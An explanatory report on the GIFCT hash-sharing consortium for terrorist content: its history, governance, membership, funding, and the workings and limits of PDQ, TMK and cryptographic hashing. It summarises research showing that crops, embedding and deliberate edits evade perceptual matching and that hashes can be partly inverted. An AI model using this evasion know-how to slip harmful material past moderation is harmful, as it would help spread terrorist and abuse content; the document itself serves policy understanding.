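# Hash-sharing consortia for harmful content, and whether the model would work for harmful AI agents

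## What a hash-sharing consortium is and how GIFCT came about

A hash-sharing consortium is a group of technology companies that share digital fingerprints, or hashes, of harmful images, videos and documents, so that each company can recognise files the others have already found. A hash is a short string of numbers that software computes from a file. A company can use it to spot copies of the file without receiving the file itself, which matters when the file shows a murder or the abuse of a child. The best-known consortium for terrorist material is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017 and which is now an independent nonprofit. Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use GIFCT's hash-sharing database.

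A hash is one kind of signal, meaning any information one company passes to another to help it find abuse. Other signals include web addresses, account names and patterns of behaviour. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, websites or other software. For example, someone might ask an agent to book a trip or to break into a company's network.

### One file on two platforms

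Suppose a moderator at platform A, a large video site, finds and removes an ISIS recruitment film. Platform A computes a hash of the film and, if the film meets GIFCT's rules for inclusion, adds the hash to the database. A week later, someone uploads the same film to platform B, a small file host whose staff have never seen it. Platform B's software hashes the upload, finds a match in the database and sends the film to a human reviewer, who confirms the match and decides what to do under platform B's own policies. This example follows the sequence in GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*.

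Platform B learns nothing about the person who uploaded the film to platform A. Members hash the raw file, so the hash carries no link to user data or to the original platform (GIFCT, 2025). Adding a hash to the database doesn't remove the film from any platform, and platform B could review the film and leave it up.

The arrangement is meant to deal with the volume of harmful material and its movement between platforms. Adam Hadley founded Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that finds terrorist material and alerts platforms to it. He writes that his small team "easily identified" 10,000 pieces of terrorist propaganda across major platforms in 30 days, and concludes that there is no upper limit to what it could find in a month. His figure shows how plentiful the material is, but not how much of it consists of copies of the same files, which is the part that hashes can catch.

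The movement between platforms is harder to count. Fink and Saltman (2025), in *Fighting Terror with Tech*, describe how an ISIS recruiter might approach someone on a large, open social network and then quickly move the conversation to a smaller, less regulated service. When the large platforms began to remove terrorist content at scale, the propaganda spread to a wide network of sites, many of them new and small. Naureen Chowdhury Fink is GIFCT's executive director and Erin Saltman runs its membership programme, so this is an insider's account, but the incentive to move to smaller sites is clear. A site with a handful of moderators cannot review everything its users post, and those moderators may be seeing a video for the first time when a richer company identified it months ago.

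### From child-abuse images to terrorist propaganda

Companies first used this kind of matching on other material. *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (Kramer, 2022) traces modern hashing of photographs and video to PhotoDNA, a tool that Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, and notes that platforms use similar technology against child sexual abuse material and copyright violations. The terrorism database adopted the method, with the added difficulty that companies do not all define "terrorist content" the same way.

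Governments pushed for the method to be applied to terrorism. Between 2014 and 2017, ISIS recruited openly on Twitter, Facebook, Tumblr and other public sites. Fink and Saltman cite an estimate of 30,000 foreign fighters from more than 85 countries by December 2015. That month, the European Commission launched the EU Internet Forum to discuss terrorist use of social media with the companies. United Nations officials and individual governments were calling similar meetings. The companies had no forum of their own, and according to Fink and Saltman, their representatives shared information in the hallways and over coffee.

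On 5 December 2016 the four largest participants, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft, made the exchange formal by announcing that they would create a shared database of hashes (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content*). *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, their joint statement as published by Google, gives the terms. The companies would start with "the most extreme and egregious" images and videos they had removed, because they thought such content probably broke all of their rules. Each company would choose which hashes to contribute and would keep its own definition of terrorist content and its own appeals process. They would share no personally identifiable information and would not remove matching content automatically.

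Those terms let four competitors cooperate without first agreeing on how to define terrorism. They agreed to share what they had found, and each would decide for itself what to do with it. GIFCT describes the database in much the same way today, but critics have strongly questioned whether members make those decisions independently in practice.

The four companies announced GIFCT on 26 June 2017 in a joint statement that all four posted (Microsoft, 2017). Governments and non-governmental organisations attended the forum's first meeting that August. The forum took up three areas of work, which Microsoft lists in a later update as technology, knowledge sharing and research. By the end of the year, the database held 40,000 hashes and seven more companies had joined it.

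At this stage GIFCT was not a separate organisation. Four companies ran it jointly, and Fink and Saltman write that it was already becoming more than they could handle when, in March 2019, a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. That September, at an event led by the New Zealand prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, the founders announced that they would turn the forum into an independent 501(c)(3), a US charitable nonprofit, with its own technology, programming and operations teams, according to GIFCT's *About* page. The new organisation began work in 2020. Its first executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, had spent more than 27 years in the US government, including in senior counterterrorism posts, according to GIFCT's *About Our Leadership*.

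Independence was useful for admitting members as well as for handling emergencies. More companies wanted to join, and an organisation with its own staff could assess applicants more consistently than a committee of their peers. However, the four founders stayed involved and became the new body's Operating Board.

### Who gets in, who pays and who decides

GIFCT sets six membership criteria. A platform must have a public policy that prohibits terrorist or violent extremist activity. It must let users report content and appeal moderation decisions, and it must publish regular transparency reports that include takedown numbers. It must publicly commit to human rights under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and explain how that commitment applies to its moderation. It must also be able to say how it works with civil society groups. The sixth criterion, on technology,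 is the loosest, because a platform only has to describe its automated moderation tools or express interest in the hash-sharing database or other technical tools.

This is a fair amount of paperwork for a small company, and small companies are among those with the most to gain from shared hashes. To help them, GIFCT gives free advice. Until 2024 it relied on Tech Against Terrorism and Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, to prepare applicants; since 2025 its own staff have run the process. They tell a company which criteria it fails and help it draft what is missing. A human rights review follows, and then GIFCT, its members and its board confirm the new member. By GIFCT's count, six platforms made a public human rights commitment during this process in 2025, and three produced a transparency report for the first time.

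GIFCT grew from its original four members to 18 by May 2022, on Kramer's count, and 33 by the end of 2024. A record seven platforms joined in 2025: Anthropic, GitHub, Roblox, Snap, SoundCloud, TikTok and 4D Hype. One member left, which brought the total to 39. GIFCT (2026) put the number at 44 in November 2026, and GIFCT's *Membership* page lists Bluesky, Linktree and Spotify among the recent arrivals. The number of independent owners is lower, because the page lists Facebook, Instagram and their parent Meta separately, as it does Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn.

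In 2022 Kramer listed services outside the forum as a structural weakness and named two that have since joined. The video host Streamable became a member in 2024 and TikTok in 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models, was a different kind of newcomer. GIFCT's breakdown of members by type of service had no entry for artificial intelligence at the end of 2024, but a year later it showed five members offering it. GIFCT's remit is still terrorism and violent extremism, so an AI company that joins gets help with terrorists who misuse its product but does not gain a channel for warnings about AI agents in general.

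X, formerly Twitter and one of GIFCT's four founders, left in 2025. GIFCT says X wanted to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts. While X still held a board seat, The Sunday Times reported that members thought its presence undermined the group's credibility, and that the organisation was concerned about material the Palestinian militant group Hamas was posting on the platform. Khaleej Times carried the story and noted that neither X nor GIFCT had responded to requests for comment. Neither GIFCT's explanation nor the news story connects these complaints to the departure. The episode shows that a company can leave a voluntary consortium, even if it helped found the consortium and terrorists use its service.

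Three of the founders, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, still lead GIFCT through standing seats on its Operating Board, which supplies the operating budget and keeps GIFCT's work in line with its mission. Bylaw changes in 2024 allowed the wider membership to elect up to two more board members each year. GIFCT's *Governance* page lists Discord and Twitch as the first elected members, serving for 2026, and Meta as chair. The board was opening another elected seat in November 2026, and voting was still under way. A separate committee of government and civil society representatives advises the board but does not direct it.

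GIFCT's budget is small for an industry of this size. Members contributed about $3.2 million in 2024, and GIFCT spent $3.3 million. In 2025 it received $3.76 million from members and outside sources and spent $3.24 million. From the end of 2021 GIFCT suggested a donation to each member based on its revenue, and its 2024 accounts list a leadership tier above $750,000 separately from other members' voluntary gifts. In 2025 it made dues mandatory to make its finances more sustainable and equitable. Depending on a few large donors is an obvious weakness when those donors also govern the organization. Mandatory dues should reduce that dependence somewhat, though GIFCT does not publish how much each company pays.

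Only $215,588 of the 2025 spending, about 7 per cent, went on the database and incident response together. Support for members cost more than five times as much. A shared list is evidently cheap to run centrally. The expensive work is finding the content, hashing every upload and reviewing the matches, and members do most of it on their own systems and at their own expense.

### Membership is not use

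Each GIFCT member decides how much to use the hash database, depending on how its service works and what staff and engineering it can spare. A company can belong without ever matching a file against the database. Members also receive alerts during attacks, briefings from outside experts, a library of reference material, and research on how extremists exploit particular platforms, and these may be the main reason some companies join.

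In its report for 2025 GIFCT names 23 services that have integrated with the database or are in the process of doing so, out of 39 members:

- Social, video and messaging services: Dailymotion, Discord, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Twitch, Vimeo, YouTube, Yubo and Zoom
- Hosting, sharing and publishing services: Bitly, Dropbox, Giphy, JustPaste.it, Mailchimp, MEGA and Patreon
- Others, including parent companies that appear in their own right: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Niantic and Yahoo

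The list is the 2024 list without X. The seven platforms that joined in 2025 are not on it, including Anthropic, TikTok and Snap, the last two of which carry large amounts of user video. Integration takes time, and some of the seven may have begun since. GIFCT also does not separate services that already match uploads from those still building the connection, so at most 23 were matching uploads at the end of 2025. The growth from 33 members to 39 is therefore a poor measure of how many more services would catch a known terrorist video.

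GIFCT describes the services on the list as focused mainly on user-generated content. A database of files is useful for such services because some of what people post is copied. For harmful AI agents, companies would need to share agent-threat signals, meaning signals that identify an agent, its operator, its tools or its conduct, because an agent is not a file that someone posts. Could companies pool these signals as they pool hashes, and which parts of the model would still work?

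## How a hash recognises a copy

In the recruitment film example, platform B recognised a file its staff had never seen because both platforms had run the same calculation on their copies and could compare the results. Such a result is called a hash, and GIFCT's database accepts two kinds. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, matches only exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash, such as PDQ for images or TMK for video, gives similar values to images or videos that look alike.

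### Exact copies

Software computes a cryptographic hash from the bits of a film's file, without analysing what the film shows. It splits the bits into blocks and works through them in order, scrambling each block together with the result so far. The result after the last block is the hash, which has 128 bits in MD5 and 256 in SHA-256. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, because the scrambling spreads the change. Software therefore checks only whether two hashes are identical, since similar hashes don't indicate similar files.

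Tom Thorley, then GIFCT's director of technology, writes in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023) that cryptographic hashes have very high precision and low recall, because they flag only exact copies of a listed file and miss every altered one. They are also quick to compute. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested Facebook's matching tools on files from Australian police investigations. They could compute an MD5 hash for 90 per cent of the files within 0.02 seconds, while PDQ took up to about 0.08 seconds. Searching a list of MD5 hashes is quick too, because the first eight bits alone rule out 99.6 per cent of the entries.

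But a video rarely stays the same file for long, because platforms compress uploads and people save videos in new formats or add a logo. Each of these changes produces a new cryptographic hash, even if a viewer would notice no difference. After the Christchurch attack of 2019, people could spread slightly altered copies of the footage that exact matching did not catch.

### From a picture to 256 bits

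According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), the company designed PDQ and TMK from its experience of detecting abuse across billions of posts, and it made both free for others to use. Open publication suits a consortium, since companies can compare perceptual hashes only if they all compute them in the same way. An independent version of PDQ on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software written in the Go language, documents the steps:

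1. The software shrinks the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. It converts colour to grey, using a weighted sum of red, green and blue in which green counts most.
3. It blurs the grey image and shrinks it again, to a grid of 64 by 64 points.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns. Some waves are broad changes from light to dark across the whole picture and others are fine ripples. The software keeps the strengths of 256 of the broadest waves, in a block of 16 by 16.
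5. It finds the median of the 256 strengths, then writes a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The 256 ones and zeros are the hash. Compression mostly removes fine detail, which steps 3 and 4 have already removed, so a compressed copy should have almost the same hash. PDQ also gives each image a quality score, which is low for pictures too uniform to produce a useful hash.

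In a shortened example with eight wave strengths instead of 256, a photograph gives 9, −3, 4, 0, −6, 7, 1 and −2. The median is 0.5, so the hash is 10100110. Compressing the photograph shifts the strengths slightly to 8, −3, 4, 1, −6, 7, 0 and −2. The median is still 0.5, but the fourth and seventh values have crossed it.

| Image | Hash | Places that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 10100110 | 0 |
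| Compressed copy | 10110100 | 2 |
| Unrelated photograph | 11000101 | 4 |

The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of places in which they differ. According to PDQ's documentation, quoted on the pkg.go.dev page, two hashes match if the distance is 31 or less out of 256. A company can choose a lower threshold to get fewer false matches or a higher one to catch more altered copies. The threshold also allows for small differences between programs. The maker of another Go version on pkg.go.dev warns that its hashes may not equal those of Facebook's original program, because the two resize images with different software.

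Allowing near matches makes searching harder, because software can no longer discard a listed hash at the first bit that differs. One solution is to divide each hash into 16 blocks of 16 bits. If two hashes differ in at most 31 places, at least one block must differ in no more than one place, since two differences in every block would make 32. The software can therefore look up the listed hashes that share a nearly identical block and compare only those in full. Dalins and colleagues used an index of this type and cut query times by about a third, and the saving increased as the collection grew.

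### Adding time for video

A company could compute a PDQ hash for every frame of a video. TMK+PDQF, or TMK for short, condenses the whole video instead. The software first resamples the video to 15 frames a second, so that copies with different frame rates line up. It then runs each frame through a version of PDQ that skips the last step and keeps the 256 wave strengths as ordinary numbers. Finally, it averages these numbers over the video in two ways. The first is a plain average of all frames, which takes up one kilobyte. The second is a set of weighted averages, whose weights follow sine and cosine waves of different lengths over the course of the video. This set takes up 256 kilobytes and preserves information about when things happen.

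To compare two videos, the software first computes the cosine similarity of their plain averages. This score is 1 if the two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and falls towards −1 as they diverge. If it reaches 0.7, the software compares the time-weighted averages, which must also score at least 0.7. A higher score means a closer match, whereas in PDQ a lower distance does. Dalins and colleagues note that the complete file is about 8,000 times the size of a PDQ hash, which is a burden for a small company with a long list to search.

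Meta later released vPDQ, which compares videos frame by frame. It calculates the share of frames in an upload that lie within the PDQ threshold of a frame in the listed video. Documents need a different method, and since about 2022 GIFCT has used one called TLSH to hash the text of PDFs. In 2023, Thorley described audio as a remaining gap.

### Why random strings almost never match and real pictures sometimes do

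Eight bits are far too few for real use. Of the 256 possible eight-bit strings, 37 differ from any given string in at most two places, so two random strings would be that close about 14 per cent of the time.

Two random 256-bit strings differ in 128 places on average, with a standard deviation of 8. PDQ's threshold of 31 is 12 standard deviations below that average. The exact chance of a match is the number of strings that differ from a given string in at most 31 places, divided by 2²⁵⁶, the number of all possible strings. This is about one in 10³⁷. GIFCT's database represented roughly 280,000 distinct images in March 2023, by Thorley's count. A platform that compared a billion uploads a day with all of them would make 280 trillion comparisons daily, and would still not expect a match by chance in the lifetime of the universe.

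McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared each of a million photographs from Flickr with 50 others chosen at random. The average PDQ distance was 128 bits and the standard deviation just over 8, almost exactly what random hashes would give. But the closest pair was only 10 bits apart, which random hashes would essentially never produce in 50 million comparisons. That pair may have been two shots of the same scene, because the researchers had removed only exact duplicates. Either way, the average is a poor guide to the rare close pairs that cause false matches.

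Such pairs arise because the hash records only the broad layout of light and dark. At 64 by 64 points, a page of plain text on white becomes a pale rectangle with faint grey stripes, and a different page can look much the same. *MONET* (2026), a paper on a large dataset of captioned images, gives examples from pHash, an older relative of PDQ with only 64 bits. The images whose hashes differed by a single bit included unrelated pictures of horizontal stripes, small objects on plain backgrounds (a bee, a coffee mug) and products centred on white (a shoe, a memory card). PDQ's longer hash separates images better, but it also discards the detail needed to tell two pages of text apart.

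Shared templates have a similar effect. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around unrelated photographs, the photographs' hashes moved closer together under most of the algorithms. The effect on PDQ was small, and the closest bordered pair was still 54 bits apart. Lookalikes with the same design cause more trouble. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports a test of matching on a catalogue of product photographs that included, for example, the same artwork on cases for different phones. With the lookalikes removed, PDQ recognised 49.5 per cent of altered copies at a threshold that falsely matched 1 per cent of unlisted images. With them left in, keeping the same error rate required a much stricter threshold, and PDQ recognised only 21.4 per cent. Propaganda posters with one group's logo and layout,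 and news graphics built on a common template, would probably cause the same difficulty.

### Small error rates and very large numbers

Even a tiny error rate produces many errors on a large platform. To take invented figures, if a platform received a billion uploads a day and its software wrongly flagged one in a million, there would be 1,000 false flags a day.

The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many real copies are uploaded. If the software finds 9,000 real copies on a day when it also makes 1,000 false matches, one flag in ten is wrong. If it finds only 100, ten flags in eleven are wrong, even with the same error rate. A reviewer who knows only that the software errs once in a million uploads may trust its flags far too much. A platform that deleted every match automatically would remove 1,000 unlisted posts a day in both cases.

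False matches also become more common as the shared list grows. If each comparison has an average chance p of a false match and the list has N entries, the expected number of false matches per upload is N times p. Kazempourradi and colleagues use this rule to show that a list of ten million items needs an error rate of one in a billion per comparison to keep false matches below 1 per cent of queries. To achieve the one-in-a-million rate of the illustration with 280,000 listed images, the rate per comparison would have to be below about four in a trillion. Doubling the list at the same threshold doubles the expected false matches for every member that uses all of it, so even entries of doubtful value add to the errors.

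### What tests of altered copies found

PDQ handles ordinary processing very well but changes in framing badly. McKeown and Buchanan altered 250,000 of their photographs and measured how much each copy's hash differed from the original's. The table gives the average differences for PDQ, converted into bits.

| Change to the photograph | Average distance (match at 31 or less) |
|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 |
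| Enlargement by half | 6 |
| Small thumbnail | 18 |
| Small watermark in one corner | 26 |
| Light crop on all sides | 83 |

Some copies can escape detection even when the average distance is below 31. The distances for watermarked photographs varied widely, so a good number of those copies would not have matched. Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images of child abuse that police had seized. It recognised 99.96 per cent of the images after a change of file format, but missed just over half after the researchers added a large opaque logo. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reviews earlier work which found that Microsoft's PhotoDNA withstands compression but not cropping.

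The newest measurements come from the October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, who took 2,000 images from a list of almost 99,000, altered each in 35 ways and searched for the originals. PDQ recognised 49.5 per cent of the altered copies at a threshold that allowed one false match in ten million comparisons. Compression and resizing caused almost no losses. After a crop that removed about half the picture's area, the original never came first in PDQ's results. PDQ also failed whenever the listed image appeared as a smaller picture within a screenshot or on top of another photograph. The overall figure depends on the researchers' choice of alterations, many of which changed the picture's geometry. PDQ would catch a much larger share on a platform where most copies are simply compressed again.

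For video, the choice of algorithm made a large difference. When Kazempourradi and colleagues simulated someone filming a screen, the TMK algorithm ranked the right original first for 99 per cent of clips and the vPDQ algorithm for none. This is probably because vPDQ counts only frames within a fixed distance of those in the original, and the new camera angle shifts every frame beyond that distance. TMK still gives a graded score for a weak resemblance. Both did badly when the clip was heavily cropped or appeared as a small window inside another video.

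Across all 24 changes, TMK recognised 63 per cent of altered clips and wrongly matched 6.6 per cent of unlisted ones. vPDQ recognised 58 per cent and wrongly matched 3.2 per cent. These rates are rough, because the test used only 120 listed clips of five seconds each, many of them from the same few animated films. The test also only simulated re-filming, and a shaky phone recording of a television might be harder to match.

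Methods based on machine learning are better at recognising cropped copies. The best image method in the benchmark recognised 75.5 per cent of altered copies, compared with 49.5 per cent for PDQ. But it stores 32 times as much data per image, and its makers trained it on images licensed only for non-commercial use, so a company might not be allowed to use it.

### Edits meant to defeat matching

All of these tests used changes that people make for ordinary reasons. Someone trying to avoid a match has a much easier task, because the edit only has to move the hash past the threshold and can leave the picture looking the same. Kazempourradi and colleagues managed this against every image method they attacked with full knowledge of how it worked. PDQ resisted for longer than the learned methods but also failed. PDQ is an open standard, which helps small companies join but also lets anyone study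 its code to find ways to evade it.

The opposite attack makes a harmless image match a listed one, and could be used to get innocent posts flagged. The researchers rarely succeeded in doing this against PDQ, even when they visibly damaged the image. The learned methods that had handled cropping best were the most vulnerable. A consortium that replaced PDQ with one of them would catch more altered copies but also expose its members to more forged matches.

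Defences are improving. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called DualShield on eight learned hashes. It cut the success rate of attackers with full knowledge of the system from 98.6 per cent to 11.8 per cent, by adding an invisible protective pattern to each image before publication and by comparing many slightly noisy versions of any two images instead of comparing the pair once.

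Neither part works well with hash-sharing. A platform cannot add a protective pattern to propaganda that its makers have already published elsewhere. The repeated comparison requires the listed image itself, but members of a hash-sharing database receive only its hash. The company that found the image could perhaps hash many noisy versions in advance and share all the hashes, but this would make the list much longer.

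### New material and context

Hash matching finds only copies of files that someone has already listed. When an attacker uploads a new video, its hash is far from every entry, so members cannot match it until a person or another detection system has identified the video and added its hash. A second film of the same attack, shot from another position, also counts as new.

A hash also carries no information about why someone posted the file. A recruiter, a journalist and a lawyer collecting evidence of a war crime may all upload identical copies, which will have identical hashes. The lawyer can hardly avoid a match, because evidence is most useful in its original form and an unaltered copy is the easiest to match. A television report that shows the footage in a small window might not match, but only because the picture has changed, and a propagandist could use the same layout.

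Adding text to an image hardly changes its hash. In the police test by Dalins and colleagues, most images with added text stayed within 10 bits of the original. An image will therefore usually still match whether its caption condemns or celebrates it. Matches in news or evidence are false in the sense that matters to the user, but adjusting the threshold cannot remove them because the software has correctly recognised the file. A person has to look at the post, the account and the surrounding text.

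### Whether anyone can turn a hash back into a picture

GIFCT now says that a hash "cannot be reverse-engineered to recreate the original material". Its *What is the hash-sharing database?* (2022) said more cautiously that hashes "cannot be easily reverse engineered". A year later, Thorley acknowledged signs that AI systems could reverse some of the hashing algorithms.

It is reasonable to claim that a cryptographic hash cannot be reversed. The scrambling leaves no trace of what the file showed, so the only general way to identify the file is to guess it, hash the guess and see whether the hashes match. Anyone who already has a file and the list of hashes can therefore check whether that file is on the list.

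A perceptual hash must preserve some of a picture's layout to recognise altered copies, and researchers have used this to reconstruct approximate images from their hashes. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) presents the first known attacks of this kind on PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash, along with a successful one on PhotoDNA. The attacker trains an AI model on many pairs of images and hashes until it can produce an approximate image from a hash alone. Much of the result is informed guesswork, because a 64 by 64 grey image with 256 shades takes up 32,768 bits and a PDQ hash has fewer than 1 per cent as many. The model fills in the rest based on the kind of pictures it has seen before.

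Kazempourradi and colleagues measured how much such reconstructions reveal. They trained a model on about 100,000 product photographs, reconstructed 5,000 others from their hashes and checked whether each reconstruction led back to the right photograph. For PDQ, about ten did (0.2 per cent), ten times the rate expected by chance. The success rate was higher, between 0.9 and 1.9 per cent, for methods that store ordinary numbers instead of single bits. TMK also stores ordinary numbers, and far more of them, so it may reveal more than PDQ, although neither study tested it.

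The current GIFCT wording is therefore too strong for PDQ, even if an outsider with a stolen list would recover blurred approximations at best. Recovering a blurred image from a propaganda film would do little harm, since its makers want everyone to see it, but even a rough likeness from an intimate image or an image of an abused child could hurt the person shown. The benchmark includes a partial remedy, a hash that mixes in a secret key. Reconstruction without the right key did no better than chance, but an attacker who had the key could still identify some images. Every consortium member that hashes its own uploads would need the key, and the protection would last only as long as all of them kept it secret.

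## What enters the shared database and who checks it

When platform B's software matches an upload to platform A's recruitment film, platform B learns that the two files look alike, but not whether the film belonged on the list. A moderator at platform A made that judgement, and GIFCT cannot check it because it has no copy of the film.

### From one company's judgement to another's

Platform A's moderator first decides whether the film breaks platform A's own rules. Platform A then decides whether it meets GIFCT's inclusion criteria for the database, which GIFCT calls its taxonomy. These criteria can be narrower than a member's own policy, so a company may delete a video that it is not allowed to list. If the film qualifies, platform A computes a hash, attaches labels that give the reasons for listing it, and adds the entry. GIFCT (2022) treats adding a hash as the member's assertion that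 the item fits the criteria, and describes no step at which a second company has to approve it. GIFCT staff can also create hashes.

Platform B then uses the labels to choose which hashes to search for, which might be all of them or only those for graphic violence. A match does not automatically remove an upload. A person at platform B is supposed to review the upload first, and can leave it up if, for example, the platform's rules allow news reports to include extracts from propaganda.

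How members act on matches is much harder to establish. Business for Social Responsibility, the consultancy that assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights in 2021, recommended that GIFCT work with outside groups to develop measures of how members use the database. At the end of 2022, GIFCT had postponed this for further discussion in 2023. In the hash-sharing chapters of its reports for 2024 and 2025, GIFCT counts hashes, items and labels, but not matches. It also doesn't publish how many matches a person reviewed, or how many posts members removed, kept or restored, so readers can't tell from the published figures how often members overrule the list.

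Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* points out that small platforms have less capacity to review what shared signals flag, and that removed material may be impossible to recover even if it had value as evidence. A small file host short of moderators is also likely to accept another company's listing without checking it.

Meta, a GIFCT member, managed the database until 2022. GIFCT then took over and asked each company to sign a new information-sharing agreement. Fourteen companies had access in 2021, including five that had never joined GIFCT. Those five lost their access. Governments have no access, and GIFCT reported no formal government requests for data from the database that year.

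### How the criteria widened

At first, members could add hashes only of images and videos made by groups on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT identifies this in its recent reports as the Security Council Resolution 1267 list, which covers al-Qaida and ISIS, but in 2022 it referred to the council's consolidated list, which combines all the council's sanctions lists. Under either list, the companies could rely on governments' decisions about who was a terrorist.

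The drawback was a database focused on one kind of terrorism. Members can label an item with the ideology behind it, and in 2022, 96.56 per cent of the hashes with such a label were marked as Islamist extremism and 1.6 per cent as white supremacy. Only a small minority of hashes had an ideology label, so these figures are a rough guide, but GIFCT itself attributes the imbalance to the sanctions list.

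The existing criteria would not have covered the gunman's video of the 2019 Christchurch attack, because he was not on any United Nations list. That year, GIFCT extended the criteria to footage that attackers livestream or record themselves. The new criteria depended on who filmed the violence and what the footage showed, regardless of the attacker's ideology. Members can list such footage only after GIFCT has activated the relevant part of its emergency procedure for that attack. As of 2022, the criteria excluded bystander footage, even if it showed the same killings.

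GIFCT extended the database again after a year of consultation, having sponsored five proposals from outside experts. GIFCT (2021) described attackers' manifestos as only one example of the harmful material that the database "can and must evolve to address". Human rights activists were concerned about over-censorship and reliance on lists, while the companies needed criteria that moderators could apply. GIFCT added three kinds of entry: manifestos, publications that carry a terrorist or violent extremist group's branding, and hashes of web addresses where listed material is hosted. A branded publication qualified only if it promoted a hate-based ideology and called for violence to advance it.

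The extension to documents has had little visible effect on the database. GIFCT compiled the manifestos with academic experts in 2022 and planned to start on branded publications in 2023. It counted about 200 distinct texts in 2022 and still counted about 200 at the end of 2025. The figures are rounded, and members can also hash a document's pages as images, so the database may contain more of this material than the count shows. But there is no sign that members have listed much of the magazines' text, which stays the same when someone changes the layout.

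GIFCT's current wording leaves unclear whether a video can be listed because of its content if no designated group or known attacker made it. GIFCT's database page bases inclusion on both a terrorist or violent extremist producer and the type of content. Its report for 2025, however, describes labels for types of behaviour as a pathway into the database in addition to the sanctions list. A moderator could read this as permission to list a video made by an unaffiliated supporter, which would otherwise be left out.

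### Labels

GIFCT uses four behavioural labels to describe the kind of terrorist or extremist behaviour in an item. About 92 per cent of all hashes had one at the end of 2025. The definitions below are shortened from GIFCT's 2022 versions, and the shares are from its report for 2025.

| Behavioural label | What it covers | Share of labelled hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | Praise, approval or celebration of attacks after the fact | 75.62% |
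| Graphic violence against defenceless people | Murder, torture, rape or serious injury of prisoners or other non-combatants | 16.02% |
| Recruitment and instruction | Attempts to win followers or give them operational guidance | 6.29% |
| Imminent credible threat | Public threats of specific, imminent violence against civilians or civilian infrastructure | 2.07% |

Glorification accounts for about 70 per cent of the database, or some 1.7 million hashes. About 13 per cent of hashes have a label for the attack they come from, and some have both kinds of label. The labels describe an item as it was when a member listed it. A threat that was imminent in 2020 no longer is, but its hash can stay in the database under the same label.

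Glorification is also the category that critics object to most, and people who do this work find it difficult. *Beyond Accuracy* (Rottier, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, includes an interview with a specialist who said the concept led to a lot of discussion. The specialist gave the example of people who post birthday greetings to Anders Breivik, who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway. The specialist was unsure whether these greetings glorified his crime, and thought that reviewers would differ. Members have to decide such cases if the glorification label alone is enough for inclusion in the database, but not if GIFCT also requires a terrorist producer, since that would exclude a fan's greeting.

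Members may label an item differently even when they agree it belongs in the database. GIFCT gives the example of the manifesto by the man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, which both celebrates terrorism and instructs readers. One member might label it as glorification, another as recruitment and instruction, and a third as both. Specialists within a single company don't always agree either. A platform that selects only hashes labelled as recruitment and instruction would miss the manifesto if the contributing member had labelled it only as glorification.

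### 2.4 million hashes and 408,000 items

GIFCT publishes both the number of hashes in the database and the number of distinct items. A distinct item is a cluster of hashed files that look identical or nearly identical to the human eye.

| | Late 2022 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | 370,000 | 408,000 | 408,000 |
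| Images | 280,000 | 330,000 | 329,000 |
| Videos | 90,000 | 78,000 | 79,000 |
| Texts | 200 | 200 | 200 |

At the end of 2025 there were about six hashes for every item. This is to be expected, because a propaganda image circulates in several sizes and with different logos, and members may hash each version with more than one algorithm.

The database grew by about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct items did not change. The simplest explanation is that members mostly added new versions of images and videos it already covered. A single video can account for many hashes. For example, members added 6,652 for one livestreamed stabbing near Moscow in December 2025. The extra hashes help because perceptual hashing often misses copies that someone has cropped or placed inside another picture.

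Members may instead have added thousands of new items and removed about as many old ones. That would be hard to reconcile with GIFCT's other figures, because GIFCT gives 123,500 both as the number of hashes members added in 2025 and as the increase in the total. Unless GIFCT used one of those descriptions loosely, members removed almost no hashes that year. A third possibility is that GIFCT changed how it groups similar files, which would change the number of items but not the hashes. Either a change like that or a large removal must explain why the number of distinct videos fell from 90,000 in 2022 to 78,000 in 2024.

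The item counts are not reliable enough to settle this. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2023* puts that year's total at about 390,000. A year later, GIFCT described 408,000 as an increase of 38,000 on 2023, which implies a 2023 total of 370,000, the same as in 2022. The discrepancy of 20,000 items is larger than many plausible yearly changes.

Even while the count stayed flat, companies may have found and removed plenty of new terrorist material without listing it, because it fell outside the criteria or nobody had time to add it. The flat count suggests that the number of hashes is a poor measure of how much new material members are sharing.

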